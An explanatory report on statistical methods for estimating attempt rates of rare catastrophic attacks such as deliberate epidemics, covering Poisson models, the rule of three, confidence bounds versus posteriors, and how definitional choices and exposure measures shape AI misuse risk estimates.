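# Estimating attempt rates for catastrophic attacks that have rarely or never occurred

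## What an attempt rate is and why an AI risk estimate needs one

An attempt rate is the expected number of attempts per year at a given kind of attack, such as a bombing, a hijacking or the release of a disease agent. Terrorism analysts estimate yearly harm by multiplying the attempt rate by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do. Researchers who study AI misuse use the same calculation to estimate how much harm a capable AI system would add by helping attackers. Analysts can find the attempt rate for common crimes by counting, but this does not work for the worst attacks, those that could kill tens of thousands of people or more, because they have happened very rarely or never.

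If no events have been recorded, dividing the number of events by the years of observation gives a rate of zero. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, point out that traditional statistical procedures produce this estimate and that hardly anyone believes it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, write that an empty record indicates a low probability but clearly does not imply a probability of zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) looked at studies of keyhole appendix operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the study, the data were still consistent with such injuries in as many as 4 of every 1,000 operations or 12 of every 100, with smaller studies allowing higher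 rates.

### Attempts, exposure and the Poisson process

In this report, an attempt is a person or group putting real effort into carrying out a given kind of attack, whether or not it succeeds. Authors choose their own threshold for "real effort". *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study from the research institute GovAI, sets it at roughly one month of work. A completed attack is an attempt in which the attacker releases or uses the weapon, even if it causes no harm. For example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin but failed to harm anyone with it.

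The exposure is the amount of observation behind a count, in years or in person-years (people multiplied by years). Multiplying a rate per person-year by the population gives a rate per year. For example, 0.1 attempts per million people per year in a population of 20 million is 2 attempts a year. Drug safety researchers have long worked with such counts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends asking of any count of zero how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many people they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters even more for terrorist plots than for side effects, because plotters try to avoid detection.

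To get from a rate to the chance of an empty record one needs a model, and the usual one is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Neither assumption is obviously true of terrorism, where one attack can inspire the next. But the model is simple, and an analyst can test its assumptions afterwards. Write λ (lambda) for the rate per year and T for the number of years. The probability of exactly k events is then

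P(k events in T years) = (λT)^k × exp(−λT) / k!

where λT is the expected number of events, exp is the exponential function and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 0 everything but the exponential equals 1, which leaves

P(no events in T years) = exp(−λT)

The exponential comes from dividing the T years into n short slices, each with a chance of λT/n of containing an event. The chance that all the slices are empty is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

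NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* gives the example of a flood with a rate of one in 100 years. Over ten years, the chance of no flood is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one is 9.5%. That is close to the expected number of floods, 0.1, but the gap widens over longer periods. Over 100 years, the expected number is 1, while the chance of at least one flood is only 63%. A rate, unlike a probability, can also exceed 1 per year.

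### Fifty years without a known case

The running example is a non-state attacker releasing a contagious pathogen to start an epidemic. Excluding disputed cases, no such release is known in the 50 years from 1976 to 2025. The table shows the chance of no releases in 50 years for several possible true rates.

| True rate of releases | Expected number in 50 years | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
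| 1 in 10 years | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 20 years | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 years | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 years | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.05 | 95% |

Fifty years without a release is strong evidence against a rate of one a decade and much weaker evidence against one in 50 years. It barely helps to tell the lowest rates apart, because the chance of such a record is 95% at one release in 1,000 years and 99.5% at one in 10,000. Yet for an event that might kill millions, the higher of those two rates means ten times as many expected deaths.

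The zero is also a count of completed attacks, while the risk calculation needs a count of attempts. Suppose that attempts follow a Poisson process with rate λ and that each one independently has a probability q of reaching a release. Releases then follow a Poisson process with rate λq, and the probability of seeing none in 50 years is exp(−50λq). If someone makes an attempt every five years on average and one attempt in 20 reaches a release, the release rate is one in 100 years. The probability of a 50-year record without a release is then 61%, even with about ten attempts in that time. The zero by itself therefore constrains only the product λq. Estimating λ requires other evidence, and the public record of attempts is patchy. Righetti warns that databases may leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned.

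### The risk formula, and where the attempt rate cancels

The basic formula has three factors:

expected yearly harm = λ × p × h

Here λ is the attempt rate, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and adds up the results over different routes of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempt rate into the number of threat actors and the number of attempts each makes per year. It likewise estimates the risk without AI first, and then how AI changes it.

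The chance of success, p, must be measured from the same event that the rate, λ, counts. If λ counts attempts, p must cover everything from the first month of effort to the epidemic. If the analyst has only a rate of releases, p should cover only the step from release to epidemic. Multiplying a release rate by the full chance of success counts the early failures twice. If one attempt in 20 reaches a release, this makes the harm estimate 20 times too low.

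Now let an AI system raise the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ and leave the other factors alone. The added harm is

λ × p₁ × h − λ × p₀ × h = λ × (p₁ − p₀) × h

The ratio of the new harm to the old is p₁/p₀. The attempt rate cancels out of this ratio, but the difference between the two harms is still proportional to it.

Righetti's estimates show how much the attempt rate matters. In one of his scenarios, AI systems coach people with science degrees through laboratory work and help them plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a group of up to five rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If every attempt rate in the model were ten times too high, the increase would still be sevenfold, but the additional deaths would fall from 12,000 a year to 1,200. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, and on that basis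 judges that the scenario would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk thresholds. With a tenth of the attempts, the figure would be about $10 billion and the scenario would fall well short of that definition.

Decisions about safeguards require an absolute estimate of risk, even though a relative estimate is much more reliable. These decisions have to weigh deaths avoided against benefits lost, and seven times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Other industries also set absolute limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

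Even the relative figure depends on the assumption that AI doesn't change the attempt rate. In the general version of the formula that Anterola and colleagues give, attempts, success and harm can each take a different value once AI is available. The ratio then includes λ₁/λ₀, the proportional change in attempts, but still not their level. Righetti assumes that people are readier to try something they expect to succeed at, so his scenario doubles the attempt rate for science graduates and for the general population, but not for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. In his inputs, laboratory success doubles for the doctorate holders and rises elevenfold for the graduates and tenfold for everyone else. Combining these increases with the doubled attempt rates, and weighting them by his baseline yearly likelihood of an attack from each group (0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%), gives a rough overall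 rise of 7.8 times, near his published seven. Without the doubling, the rise is 4.6 times, so a good part of his sevenfold estimate comes from a judgement about how many more people would try.

If the attempt rates for all three groups are wrong by the same factor, the error cancels from the ratio, but an error in only one group's rate does not. If people with biology doctorates alone were ten times less likely to make an attempt than Righetti assumes, the same rough calculation would give an eighteenfold rise, because most of the remaining risk would come from the people whom AI helps most. The relative increase would be more than twice as large, even though total risk would be lower.

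*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to Murray and colleagues' methodology, models nine cyberattack scenarios. It reports that the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contribute to the increase in risk, and that none of the four plays the key role. Analysts have many past cyberattacks to work from, but for biological attacks Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

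### Confidence bounds, credible intervals and which average to use

Nobody can determine the attempt rate directly from the historical record, so estimates of it come with a range. Two quite different kinds of range have similar names.

An upper confidence bound is the highest rate that an analyst cannot reject from the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. In the table above, a rate of one release in 10 years would produce no releases in 50 years only 0.7% of the time, so an analyst rejects it. A rate of one in 50 years would produce none 37% of the time, so the analyst does not reject it. The bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Someone who applied this procedure to many different records would set the bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound calculated from one particular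 record.

To say how likely the true rate is to fall within a given range, one must start with a view of which rates are plausible. The prior is that view written as a probability distribution. Combining it with the data gives the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior's probability. This is what most readers want to know, but the interval depends on the prior.

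Winkler and colleagues show how much a confidence bound and a Bayesian estimate can differ on the same data. Radiologists have given a new contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The usual 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who expects the new one to be similar might start with a prior that averages 0.15% and puts 95% of its probability below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, 95% of the posterior lies below 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the confidence bound. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the second also uses what the analyst knew or believed about the old agent.

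A posterior is a distribution, but a risk formula usually takes a single number, such as the median or the mean. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, and the mean is the average of all the values, weighted by their probability. For rare events the two can be far apart. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability to a rate of one attempt in 10,000 years and 10% to a rate of one in 20 years. The median is one in 10,000 years. The mean is about one in 200, some fifty times higher. Nearly all of the mean comes from the less likely possibility, which accounts for most of the expected deaths but has no effect on the median. Expected harm is an average and rises in proportion to the rate, so the mean is the right figure to multiply by p and h, provided that the uncertainties about the three are independent.

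An upper bound is no better as a substitute, even for someone who wants to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8% using the 95% upper bound for the false alarm rate, and 5.3% using the posterior mean. The upper bound, though meant to be conservative, made a false alarm look more likely and so made the danger to the child look smaller.

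When estimating probabilities over long periods, the analyst should keep the whole distribution of rates instead of reducing it to the mean. In the two-rate example, putting the mean rate into the Poisson formula gives a 14% chance of at least one attempt in 30 years, whereas averaging the chances under the two rates gives 8%.

Published estimates do not always make clear whether they report a mean or a median. Righetti describes his baseline of 2,000 deaths a year as expected deaths, but it is the median of his simulations, which have a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), that range implies a mean of about 9,000, more than four times the published figure, under the same assumptions about how often people attempt an attack.

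## Defining the event, the period and the exposure

An estimated attack rate depends on what the analyst counts as an event. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, names the identification of terrorist events as the first challenge in working out how rare large attacks are. Published counts differ even when they come from the same records. *Bioterrorism* found 33 attacks with biological agents in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, while the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* gives 38 for the same database and years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found estimates of biological crime and terrorism ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year across several sources.

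### What counts as an attempt

The analyst first has to decide which intentions count. The worldwide flu outbreak of 1977 may have begun with a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, according to work that Righetti cites, in which case it belongs in the count only if accidents do. Deliberate attackers also differ in what they want. In 1984, according to *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks*, the Rajneeshee cult spread salmonella in restaurants and grocery stores in Oregon to keep opponents from voting in a county election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. An analyst who counts deliberate poisonings would include this attack, but one who counts only attempts to kill would not.

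Restricting which weapons count can reduce the total just as sharply. In a database of plots by violent non-state actors, Righetti found 48 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, but only 13 after excluding toxins. Toxins, such as ricin, are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. Most pathogens that terrorists have tried to use do not spread that way either.

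The rate also depends on how far an attempt must have gone to be counted. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports that that database includes planned violence and threats of violence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, taken from an earlier risk assessment, to estimate a rate of about one a year. They note that many of the events in such lists are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. One a year is therefore far too high a rate for serious attempts, even though the incidents did occur.

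Some analysts also require a minimum number of deaths, which is easy to confuse with a number of casualties, since casualties include the injured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties. The sect's attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center. It would therefore count under a threshold of 1,000 casualties but not under one of 100 deaths. If the definition requires actual deaths, such as the 10,000 in Righetti's definition of an epidemic, the rate also counts only successful attacks, so the risk formula no longer needs a separate probability of success.

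Whether the definition includes attacks by states matters most for the deadliest events, because states have killed far more people with these weapons than terrorists have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list 18 cases of use or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack in China during the Second World War set off an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. If the definition includes states and the period goes back to the 1930s, there has been at least one deliberately started epidemic.

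Terrorism counts can also mistakenly include state attacks. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* reports that nerve gas accounted for 2.1% of 292 incidents, with an average of 224 deaths, which implies about 1,300 deaths in about six incidents. Aum's two sarin attacks, at Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo, killed a total of 20 people, according to the think tank CNAS (2011). Nearly all the other deaths most likely come from the 2013 attack on Ghouta, Syria, which Western governments blame on the Syrian army.

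Righetti's limit of five people excludes Aum. The database of non-state plots excludes criminal acts with no ideological motive, and whether the anthrax letters fall under this exclusion is a matter of judgement. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, and one theory is that he wanted political support for his vaccine programme.

### One campaign or many attacks

Aum released biological agents repeatedly and failed each time. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts*, concludes that the failures did not deter the sect and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. A Poisson process assumes independent events, but these releases all followed from one group's decision. Counting the campaign as one attempt fits the definition of an attempt better, but the chance of success must then be the chance that any release in the campaign succeeds.

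Suppose that one group in 50 years runs a campaign of five releases, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An analyst can multiply one campaign by 41% to get 0.41 successful campaigns in 50 years, or five releases by 10% to get a similar figure, 0.5 successful releases. If the analyst mixes the units, one campaign times 10% gives an answer about four times too low, and five releases times 41% gives one about five times too high.

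### Five cases under three definitions

The table applies three definitions to five well-known cases, counting each campaign once. The totals show only how the definition changes the count, because the table is not a full list of incidents.

| Case | Chemical or biological attack by a non-state attacker | Release of a biological agent or toxin by a non-state attacker | Release of a contagious pathogen by a non-state attacker to start an epidemic |
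|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee salmonella poisonings, 1984 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases, 1990s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Islamic State's chemical attacks, 2010s | Yes | No | No |
| **Campaigns** | **5** | **3** | **0** |
| **Separate attackers** | **4** | **3** | **0** |

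Aum used botulinum toxin and anthrax, neither of which passes from person to person. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on key insiders. Salmonella can pass between people, but the Rajneeshees wanted to cause local illness, not an epidemic.

Islamic State is hard to classify because it governed territory and fought a war. UN investigators concluded that it used mustard gas in Syria, at Marea in 2015 and at Umm Hawsh in 2016. An analyst studying hidden plots by small groups might well exclude it. Including it and counting each battlefield use separately would make it dominate the total. Righetti notes that both al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards non-contagious weapons, possibly because contagion could kill their own side.

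### Checking the zero

The running example uses the strictest definition in the table and covers 1976 to 2025. Righetti found no epidemic deliberately caused by terrorists, and Anterola and colleagues (2026) describe the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era as effectively zero. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe non-state use of biological weapons so far as basic, and give the contamination of salad bars in Oregon as their example.

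A few cases come close. The 1977 flu was contagious and spread round the world, but the proposed unnatural origins are a vaccine trial and an accident, so it fails on intent. *Bioterrorism* reports that extremist groups tried to incite people to spread COVID-19 deliberately, but the epidemic was already under way, so anyone who did this would not have started one. A looser wording, "deliberately spreads a contagious disease", would include such acts. It would also include an outbreak of the dysentery bacterium *Shigella* among laboratory workers, in which the target was a handful of colleagues. *From pandemics to preparedness* dates that outbreak to 1997 and treats it as a warning about insiders and intentional misuse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also discuss two anthrax outbreaks of disputed origin, one with more than 17,000 human cases, but the suspects in both are states, and anthrax is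 not contagious between people.

The count is zero, but this is more certain for epidemics than for releases. A deliberate epidemic that killed thousands would be hard to miss, whereas a release that infected nobody might leave no trace. The public learned about Aum's biological releases only after the police moved against the sect in 1995.

### When the clock starts

People tend to start studying a danger after an alarming event, which then becomes the start of the record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how, after two such events, public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. The review itself covers the roughly 25 years since Aum was active.

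The estimated attack rate depends on when the record starts, even though the history is the same. For example, the 1995 Tokyo subway attack is the only undisputed case of a non-state group killing at least ten people with a nerve agent. A record from 1970 to 2025 has one event in 56 years, a record that starts in 1995 has one in 31 years, and a record that starts in 1996 has none in 30 years.

If events follow a Poisson process with true rate λ, and the record begins with an event that is included in the count and runs for T years after it, the expected count is 1 + λT. The estimated rate therefore averages λ + 1/T, which is too high by 1/T. With a true rate of one event in 100 years and T = 30, the estimate averages about one in 23 years, more than four times the true rate.

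Under this model, starting the period just after a particular event does not bias the estimate, because the chance of an event in the following years does not depend on what went before, though it discards the data from earlier years. Starting just after the latest event does bias the estimate, because that period contains no events whatever the true rate.

White uses a historical example to show that the absence of an event from the record is weak evidence that it won't happen. In 1864 a forecaster relying on past data would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years. Assassins then killed Lincoln in 1865, Garfield in 1881 and McKinley in 1901. Counting from Lincoln's death to 1904 gives a rate of one killing every 13 years, but starting the count with the first president in 1789 gives one every 39 years.

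The end date can matter too. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents* counts 292 incidents up to 2015, while *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, using the same database, counts 383 up to 2017. Different inclusion rules may explain some of the gap, but Islamic State was also using chemical weapons in those years.

### Leaving out the nearest case

A narrow definition can be appropriate. If the question is how often somebody releases a contagious pathogen to start an epidemic, Aum's anthrax does not belong in the count. But it is a mistake to choose the definition after looking at the cases and then use the resulting zero as evidence about a wider group of people. Every event has some feature that sets it apart, so an analyst who keeps adding conditions will always reach zero.

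Aum is the most worrying case. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect a key data point because there are so few others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, and Righetti reports the view that it might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. Aum counts as one case in estimating how often a group wants to kill on this scale, but it adds nothing to a count of contagious releases, so a reader who sees only that count, which is zero, would not learn about Aum.

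Righetti's appendix uses a partial count for ambiguous cases. Rose Hadshar, a researcher, reviewed organisations that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2024 and judged which would have turned to pandemic agents if these had been feasible. She found one strong case, Aum, and six possible ones, and put the expected total at about 2.5. This estimate rests on guesses about what people would have done, but it is more informative than classifying each case as a yes or a no. The start date also matters, because one of the six, a group called R.I.S.E. that wanted to destroy most of humanity, was active in 1972, four years before the running example's window opens.

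### Calendar years or person-years

Measuring exposure in calendar years gives every year equal weight. That is reasonable if attempts come from a few organisations whose number depends little on population, but less so for lone attackers, because a larger population contains more potential attackers. The world had about 4.1 billion people in 1976 and 8.2 billion in 2025. Fifty years at an average of about 6.2 billion is 310 billion person-years, or 38 years at today's population. If the number of people with the relevant skills had instead grown linearly to five times its starting size, the 50 years would be equivalent to 30 at the present number. With such growth, 50 years without an attempt is weaker evidence of a low current rate than it would be if the number of potential attackers had been constant.

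Measuring exposure in person-years can also introduce errors, as Righetti's figures show. His main text divides two relevant events in 30 years by 200 million person-years, which gives 0.01 attempts per million people per year. The appendix reaches nearly the same rate from about 6.5 events among 21 million people over 30 years, or 630 million person-years. The rates agree by coincidence, because the appendix counts about three times as many events over about three times the exposure. Dividing the main text's two events by the appendix's exposure would give 0.003, about a third of the original rate.

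A larger slip affects his comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents. In the appendix, he divides the 32 plots since the Second World War by roughly 14 billion person-years, based on an average of 175 million adults, and correctly gets about one plot per 400 million person-years. In the main text, he misstates this as 32 plots per 400 million person-years and rounds it to 0.1 per million, about forty times the appendix's rate. The 0.1 figure is one of his reference points for the rate he adopts for science graduates, 0.03 per million.

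The analyst also has to decide whose years to count. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology. Over 30 years that is 4.5 million person-years, so a single case has a large effect on the rate. The rate is zero if the anthrax letters do not count. If they do, and the FBI was right about Ivins, it is 0.2 per million person-years, close to the 0.3 that Righetti uses.

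### Write the definition, then count

The analyst should fix the definition before looking at the cases, in enough detail that a second person could apply it and get the same count. It should specify the intent, weapon, stage, deaths and attacker, whether a campaign counts as one attack or several, and the dates, place and population covered. The analyst should then list every borderline case with the reason for including or excluding it, and report the count alongside the counts from one looser and one stricter definition.

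For the running example, the main count is zero in 50 years. A stricter definition that also requires 10,000 deaths must give zero too, because any event that met it would already be in the main count. A looser definition that covers any biological agent or toxin, but requires an intention to kill on a mass scale, includes Aum and gives one campaign in 50 years. Counting the anthrax letters would make it two, but they included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that mass killing was not the aim.

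Estimating the main rate from the looser one requires multiplying the looser rate by the chance that such a group would choose a contagious pathogen and get as far as releasing it. If that chance were one in ten, a rate of one campaign in 50 years would imply one contagious release in 500 years. The one in ten is a guess, stated explicitly so that readers can dispute it.

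## Setting an upper bound when no events have been observed

An analyst who has counted no releases in 50 years can still work out how high the release rate might be. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate λ at which the chance of no events in T years falls to 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, and so

λ = 3.00/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the running example, T is 50 years, so the upper bound is 0.06 releases a year, or about one every 17 years.

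The upper bound of 0.06 a year, which is 3 divided by 50 years without an event, depends on how the analyst measures exposure. Counted in person-years, those 50 years amount to only 38 at today's population, which raises the bound on today's rate to 0.079 a year. If the analyst instead counts only people with the relevant skills, and their number grew fivefold over the period, the 50 years amount to 30 and the bound is 0.10. If investigators would have noticed only half of all releases, the original bound doubles to 0.12. The bound would also be higher if attacks came in clusters, because the derivation assumes a constant rate and independent events.

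All these figures are bounds on releases, not attempts. If one attempt in 20 results in a release, 0.06 releases a year corresponds to 1.2 attempts a year. The absence of recorded releases is therefore, by itself, compatible with about 60 attempts since 1976.

### The version for yes-or-no trials

The Poisson version suits events that can happen at any moment. Other counts come from separate trials with a yes-or-no result, such as patients who did or did not react to a drug. If each trial has a chance p of producing the event, then n independent trials all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

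p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) gives this as the exact bound and traces it to Clopper and Pearson (1934). When n is large, p is small, so ln(1 − p) is close to −p and the bound is close to 3/n. When n is small, 3/n is too high.

| Trials without an event | Exact 95% bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
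| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

With two trials, 3/n is 150%, which is impossible for a probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the 3/n approximation for more than 30 patients, though it notes that the error is already minor at 20.

In terrorism research, the yes-or-no version of the bound applies to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and samples are small because few attempts are known. If ten serious attempts at some kind of attack had all failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 26%. An analyst can also treat each year as a trial. Fifty years without a release then give a bound of 5.8% on the yearly chance of at least one release, the same chance that the Poisson bound of 0.06 releases a year implies.

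### Other confidence levels, and records with a few events

For a record with k events, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer events would have a chance of only 5%. Writing m for λT, the expected number of events, the analyst solves

exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

and divides m by T. For k = 0 this reduces to the rule of three.

| Events recorded | Confidence level | Upper bound on the rate | Bound for 50 years, per year |
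|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, one-sided | 2.30/T | 0.046 |
| 0 | 95%, one-sided | 3.00/T | 0.060 |
| 0 | 95%, two-sided | 3.69/T | 0.074 |
| 0 | 99%, one-sided | 4.61/T | 0.092 |
| 1 | 95%, one-sided | 4.74/T | 0.095 |
| 2 | 95%, one-sided | 6.30/T | 0.126 |
| 3 | 95%, one-sided | 7.75/T | 0.155 |

A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves out 2.5% at each end. But a rate cannot be below zero, so when no events have been observed, the interval leaves out nothing at the lower end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that it therefore really gives 97.5% confidence. Conroy (2008), replying to a user of the statistics program Stata, ran its exact Poisson calculation for no events in 1,000 and got an upper limit of 0.0036889, which the program labelled as a one-sided 97.5% interval. Two analysts who have both observed no events can therefore publish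 "95%" upper bounds that differ by 23% if one uses a one-sided interval and the other a two-sided one.

The first event raises the bound by only 58%, from 3.00/T to 4.74/T, because the bound for an empty record is already a rate at which the analyst would expect three events. At that rate, the chance of seeing one or none is 20%. The rate has to rise to 4.74/T before that chance falls to 5%.

Observing one event changes the lower bound much more than the upper bound. The lower bound is zero when no events have been observed, and a single event raises the 95% lower bound to 0.051/T, the rate at which one or more events would have had only a 5% chance. Under the looser definition that counts Aum's campaign, the lower bound is about one campaign in 975 years and the upper bound is about one in 10.5 years.

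An upper bound is harder to set when the count may include false alarms. Narsky's *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic* gives a physics example in which three events were observed and 6.5 were expected from other causes. One standard procedure gives an upper limit of 0.18 on the expected number of real events, and another gives 3.39. A tally of attacks that includes misclassified accidents or natural outbreaks would have the same problem.

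The 3 in the rule is the expected number of events at the highest rate that the data allow, and it is easy to mistake for a forecast. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule by saying that after n patients without a reaction, three reactions among another n patients would be quite possible. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to treating three as an upper limit on a future count, and a short calculation supports them. If two consecutive 50-year periods have the same rate, each event is equally likely to fall in either. With four events, the chance that all fall in the second period is 1/16, or 6%. With five, it is 1/32, or 3%. At 95% confidence, 50 years without an event are therefore compatible with up to four events in the next 50.

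### From surgery to threat assessment

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), nobody knows who devised the rule, but medical authors were discussing it by 1975. Later writers usually cite *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

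Doctors needed the rule because the usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval fails when no events are observed. The formula takes the observed proportion p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no events, p and the margin of error are both zero, so even the smallest study would look perfectly precise. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) note in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* that researchers who saw no adverse events commonly reported no interval.

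*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* introduced the rule to surgeons in 1995, when many were reporting keyhole operations without a death. The paper quotes a claim that keyhole surgery was the "method of choice" for removing an appendix, and calls such statements premature or even irresponsible if they rest on single studies. A government makes the same mistake if it declares a threat negligible after a few years without an attack.

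### The most probable event not yet seen

The rule of three applies to one kind of event that the analyst chose in advance. In threat assessments, analysts often list possible attacks and then pick out the ones that have never happened. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on a list of 20 kinds of attack, one bound might well be too low.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the largest probability among all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared. In their model, each of n observations records whether each of M kinds was present or absent, and the kinds are independent. The simplest bound that holds for all the unseen kinds at once is

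ln(M/α)/n

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. With M = 1, this is the rule of three again. For 20 kinds of attack and 50 years of yes-or-no records, it gives a yearly chance of 12%, about double the bound for a single kind. For 100 kinds it gives 15%, so the length of the list matters less than one might expect.

M has to include the kinds that have already happened. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the unseen kinds makes the bound unreliable, because the data determine which kinds those are. They also derive a tighter bound for lists on which many kinds have already appeared. They prove that when nobody can write the full list in advance, no useful bound based only on the number of observations is always valid. Their alternative uses how often the known kinds have occurred. Threat analysts are often in this position, because attackers can invent methods that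 nobody has listed.

### Why the bound is not an estimate of the rate

A high bound can result from a short record. Hammad and colleagues describe a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, with no cases of liver failure. The bound is one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally strikes one person in 100,000 a year, the trial can only rule out rates more than 100 times the normal one. The bound would be the same even if the drug were harmless.

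The rule of three also gives a high bound for attacks that have only recently become possible, because their record is short. If a method has been available for three years and never used, the bound is one attack a year. If it has been available for 80 years and never used, the bound is about one every 27 years. An analyst who ranked the two by their bounds would put the newer one first even if it were far less likely. Drug regulation has a similar problem. According to Hammad and colleagues, official guidance is for companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

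An example shows why it is wrong to say the bound has a 95% probability of being above the true rate. Imagine 1,000 kinds of attack, each observed for 50 years. Unknown to the analyst, 900 of them happen at a rate of 0.07 a year and the other 100 at 0.001 a year. By chance, about 27 of the 900 will have an empty record, as will about 95 of the 100. An empty record gives a bound of 0.06 a year, which is too low for those 27. The bounds for all the other kinds are high enough, so the procedure is correct for 97% of the 1,000, meeting its 95% guarantee. But of the 122 kinds with an empty record, only 95, or 78%, have a rate below the bound. A different mix of rates would give a different percentage. The bound is also a 95% credible limit only if the analyst starts from a particular prior, such as one that treats all rates as equally plausible.

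### Putting the bound, or zero, into a harm estimate

Using the upper bound in place of the mean rate can greatly inflate a harm estimate. Righetti's baseline of a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year implies about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic. Since no such epidemic has happened in 50 years, the bound on that rate is also 0.06 a year, 40 times his figure. Using it would give 80,000 expected deaths a year. His sevenfold increase from AI would then add 480,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, a loss of about $4 trillion at his valuation. Both calculations make the same assumptions about what AI can do, so the difference comes entirely from using a bound that is high because the record is short.

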